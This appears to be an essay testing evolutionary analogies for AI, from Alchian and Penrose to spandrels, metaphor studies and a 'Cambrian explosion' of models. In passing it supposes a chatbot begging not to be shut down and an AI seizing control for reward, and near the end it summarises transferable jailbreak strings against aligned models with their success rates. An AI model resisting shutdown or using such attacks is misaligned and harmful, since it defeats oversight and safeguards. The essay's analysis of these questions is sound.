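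Hanson's best point was that Yudkowsky's alternative, a theory about processes that improve their own ability to search, was new and untested. One reader added that "optimization process" was as broad a category as Hanson's. But economists tested their abstractions on economies in which people did most of the work. In *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, a character says that watching many people sleep teaches us a good deal about how long the next person will sleep, less about a cat's sleep, and even less about death. Hanson was right to judge an abstraction by its usefulness, but Bartha's second condition implies that usefulness in past economies counts for AI only if the same causes will be at work.

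### Penrose and the evolution of firms

Economists often assume that firms maximise profit, although no manager knows the future well enough to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, tried to show that the assumption could still be useful. Plants grow towards the sunny side of a building without intending to, because the leaves that get more light grow faster. Similarly, firms that happen to make a profit survive and the rest close, whatever their managers intended. Alchian compared heredity to imitation, mutation to innovation, and natural selection to profit.

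Edith Penrose, later known for her theory of how firms grow, objected in 1952 that biological analogies suggest explanations that "do not depend upon the conscious willed decisions of human beings" (quoted by Liberty Fund, 2017). She argued that calling an innovation a chance mutation leaves it unexplained, but that we can understand it as somebody's attempt to do something.

According to Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, Penrose accepted analogies that brighten a dull passage or help a reader picture a process. But she thought an analogy meant to explain something needed some reason to believe that the two cases have enough in common. She also complained that biological language makes the growth of firms seem inevitable and distracts people from ethics and public policy. The same could be said of the claim that the "fittest" AI systems will inevitably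 win, which makes the decisions of a few companies and governments sound like events outside anyone's control.

Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not need the biology. An early draft had none, and he added it because readers thought it would help. Penrose then quoted Alchian's own statement that the approach embodied the principles of biological evolution. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, largely supports Alchian, tracing his reasoning to statistics. His argument, which anyone can check without knowing biology, is that if enough firms behave differently and there is enough competition, the survivors will tend to be those whose behaviour suited the market.

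Later economists gave a more ambitious reply. Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues (*In defence of generalized Darwinism*, 2008) say that some critics confuse analogy with generalisation. On their view, Darwin's core principles cover social and economic entities as well as organisms, so the differences between firms and animals are no objection. Hendrycks takes the same position on AI. Boudry and Friederich replied to him that such minimal conditions leave the result open, and their reply applies to firms too. The economist Guido Buenstorf objected in 2006 that treating a firm's routines as replicators leaves out details that matter economically. For AI, one such detail is who decides which systems to copy, and why.

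The economists disagree about where to start. In 2007 Richard Nelson recommended studying what firms do and building a theory around that, while Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen preferred to start with a good general theory and derive hypotheses to test. Penrose became more sympathetic to evolutionary economics and told Hodgson that she no longer took human deliberation for granted. Her original objection still applies to any account that ignores the decisions that control the result.

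### Gould and Lewontin's spandrels

Even in nature, where nobody designs traits, people can be too quick to say what a trait is for. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and Lewontin attacked this habit in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). The paper begins with the cathedral of St Mark's in Venice, whose dome rests on rounded arches. Any dome built this way leaves tapering spaces between the arches, called "spandrels". Artists filled the ones at St Mark's with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the builders had made the spaces for them.

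Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists break an organism into traits and invent a use for each. If one story fails, they try another, and they seldom consider that the trait may be a by-product. For example, David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy most the first time. Barash inferred that they had evolved to guard against rivals while a rival could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the birds might have learned that the dummy was harmless. Barash could have tested this by showing some males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid. Other researchers repeated the experiment, with variations, on a related species and could not confirm his result.

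Queller (1995) answered with a parody, *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, which called the original a "rhetorical programme". The biologist Ernst Mayr had given a more useful reply in 1983, arguing that asking what an organ is for had driven progress in physiology for centuries. Asking why veins have valves, for example, helped William Harvey discover that blood circulates. Mayr's defence works because Harvey went on to experiment, so it supports asking what an organ is for only when the answer is then tested.

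Suppose a chatbot begs its user not to switch it off. An adaptive explanation would be that begging helped keep earlier chatbots in use. But the chatbot might instead have learned to beg from the many passages in its training text where people plead for their lives, even if begging had never affected which models developers kept. To test these explanations, researchers could train otherwise identical models with and without those passages, and check whether developers had kept earlier models because they begged.

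### Turner on suggestive names

A technical name can also suggest a conclusion that nobody has argued for. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner quotes this advice in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024) and applies it to his own field. In reinforcement learning, for example, "reward" is a number that determines how the software changes the system's parameters. The name suggests that the trained system wants that number, but this would have to be shown separately.

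Turner also thinks that much of the case for AI accident risk depends on "a set of subtle word games". Many commenters on *Dreams of AI alignment* accepted his criticism of the vocabulary but not this claim. One asked him about a well-known argument that a trained AI might seize control to secure its reward. Turner said that without the word "reward" there is less reason to single out that goal among the many a system might learn. The commenter thought the argument would still hold if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Other readers wanted critics to identify the faulty step in an argument instead of objecting to its vocabulary. One feared that precise-sounding substitutes would hide how little anyone understands about agency.

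The most practical suggestion was to use a concrete example throughout the argument. If somebody says that "unbounded optimisation wants to take over the world", a listener can ask for an example. The speaker might describe an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible, and the listener can then ask whether present systems want anything in that way.

The claim that "selection pressure made the model deceptive" could refer to training or to the market. To investigate it, a developer would examine the raters' scores in the first case and sales in the second.

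### Whether metaphors change what people think

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky tested whether wording of this kind influences people. They gave readers a short report on rising crime in an invented city, with crime described as either a beast or a virus. In one of the five experiments, 71 per cent of those given the beast version proposed stronger enforcement, compared with 54 per cent of those given the virus version. Few readers thought the metaphor had influenced them. The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report, which suggests that it had worked by shaping how people read the facts.

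Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four follow-up experiments in 2014, adding a version without a metaphor, and found that the metaphors had no effect. Reading about crime increased support for enforcement whichever version people read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the effect again in 2015, after checking which policies people now associated with each metaphor. The effect seems to depend heavily on the details of the test, so 17 percentage points is a poor guide to how much a metaphor usually changes people's views.

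More recent studies have examined metaphors for AI. Pranav Khadpe and colleagues (2020) had 260 people work with what they believed was an AI assistant. Hidden humans operated it without knowing how it had been described. People rated the assistant more highly when the metaphor describing it suggested low competence, such as "toddler", than when the metaphor suggested an expert, perhaps because the assistant exceeded their expectations. *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, collected metaphors for AI from more than 12,000 Americans over a year. The metaphors, together with the warmth, competence and human likeness they implied, explained about 21 per cent of the variation in trust and 18 per cent of the variation in willingness to use AI. People who already trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors, so this does not show that the metaphors caused the trust. Neither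 study tested comparisons with evolution.

A metaphor can affect policy without changing public opinion, because lawyers and officials often decide which existing rules apply to a new thing by asking what it resembles. Matthijs Maas's *AI Is Like…* (2023) catalogues 55 analogies for AI and traces the influence of such comparisons from a technology's invention to court judgments. In a lawsuit that began in 2023, artists called an image generator a "21st-century collage tool", which suggests that it cuts up and reuses their work. Its defenders compare it with a student who learns by looking at pictures. Whether courts compare AI with a wild or a domesticated animal could also decide who pays for harm caused by AI. In English law, someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable for any harm it does, however careful they were, while a dog's owner is often liable only if they knew it was dangerous.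 Maas warns against using analogies unthinkingly, but he does not want to ban them.

### A procedure for testing a comparison

These disputes suggest six steps for anyone who wants to use an evolutionary comparison, or to check somebody else's.

1. State the exact inference in plain words, without the metaphor.
2. Name what caused the projected feature in the source, and what would play the same part in AI.
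3. List the differences that could break that causal link, and ignore the others.
4. Try a rival source and see whether it leads to a different conclusion.
5. Look for direct evidence about AI, and give it more weight than the comparison.
6. Say in advance what result would refute the claim.

### Is AI undergoing a Cambrian explosion?

The Cambrian period began about 539 million years ago, and most of the major groups of animals appear in the fossil record within roughly the next 25 million years. Writers on technology often say that AI is having a "Cambrian explosion". The roboticist Gill Pratt made one of the more careful versions of the comparison in *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* (2015). He cited the theory that animals diversified because they had evolved eyes, and suggested that deep learning and shared data could do something similar for robots.

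A "Cambrian explosion" of AI might mean many more AI systems or many more kinds of them. Biologists distinguish the number of species from the variety of body plans, and the Cambrian is famous for the variety of its body plans. The comparison therefore implies that fundamentally different AI designs will multiply quickly.

The causal link is weak because biologists still disagree about what caused the Cambrian explosion. Besides eyes, they have proposed rising oxygen, competition between predators and prey, and a lack of established rivals. If oxygen was the main cause, its counterpart in AI might be cheap computing, and variety could keep growing as chips improve. If the main cause was a lack of rivals, variety should stop growing once a few designs are established.

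The most important difference is that an AI company can adopt a rival's design within months, whereas an early arthropod could not adopt a mollusc's body plan. This borrowing tends to make AI designs more alike. Some of the apparent suddenness of the Cambrian explosion may be due to shells and other hard parts, which fossilise well. Similarly, the number of AI models may seem to have grown suddenly partly because it became easy to publish them.

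The early car industry is a better source of comparisons, because people designed the products, copied one another and chose what to buy. American manufacturers built 4,192 cars in 1900, of which 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 on electricity and 936 on petrol. Within a few decades almost all new cars ran on petrol. This suggests that AI designs will converge even as the number of products rises sharply.

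We can get direct evidence by counting the designs in use, with a measure from ecology. The effective number of designs is 1/Σ*p*², where *p* is the share of systems that use each design. Ten equally common designs give 10. If one design has 90 per cent of the market and ten others have 1 per cent each, the effective number is about 1.2. For American cars in 1900, the number was 2.8, and it fell towards 1 as petrol took over.

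Nobody seems to have published such a series for AI, but the available evidence supports the car comparison. Developers have shared more than two million models, which can be compared to species, on the website Hugging Face, and most are adaptations of a few families. AI has few basic designs, which can be compared to body plans. Nearly all leading language models use some version of the transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017.

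Supporters of the Cambrian claim could make it testable by predicting that the effective number of designs among widely used systems will at least double within five years. If that number stays flat while the number of models grows, they should give up the phrase. They would also need to define in advance what counts as a separate design, or they could pass the test by relabelling small variations as new designs.

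### The case for keeping analogies

A comparison that fails this test still gives researchers something to measure. That is the best reason to keep using analogies where direct evidence is missing, as it is for AI systems far more capable than today's. Even Yudkowsky called his own argument about self-improving AI "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

An analogy can also lead to a useful precaution. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997), Stephanie Forrest, Anil Somayaji and David Ackley observed that genetic variety helps a population survive disease, whereas millions of computers ran identical software and so shared the same weaknesses. They proposed making small random changes to each machine, such as rearranging a program in memory. Operating systems now routinely randomise memory layouts. Engineers can test how well this stops attacks without assuming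 that computers resemble animals in any other respect.

The same idea suggests a danger for AI if most products are built on a few related models. Irish farmers in the 1840s depended largely on one variety of potato. They grew it from pieces of earlier potatoes, so the plants were almost genetically uniform, and blight destroyed the crop. By analogy, a trick that defeats one model's safeguards should work best on closely related models.

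Andy Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, produced evidence on whether related models share weaknesses, although they did not start from a biological comparison. They found strings of characters that made freely available models comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models. Their most effective combination worked more than 80 per cent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but only about 2 per cent on Anthropic's Claude 2. They suggest that the attacks may have worked better on OpenAI's models because one of the models used to find the strings had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Researchers could test that explanation by training models on one another's answers to different degrees and measuring how often the same attack works on both.
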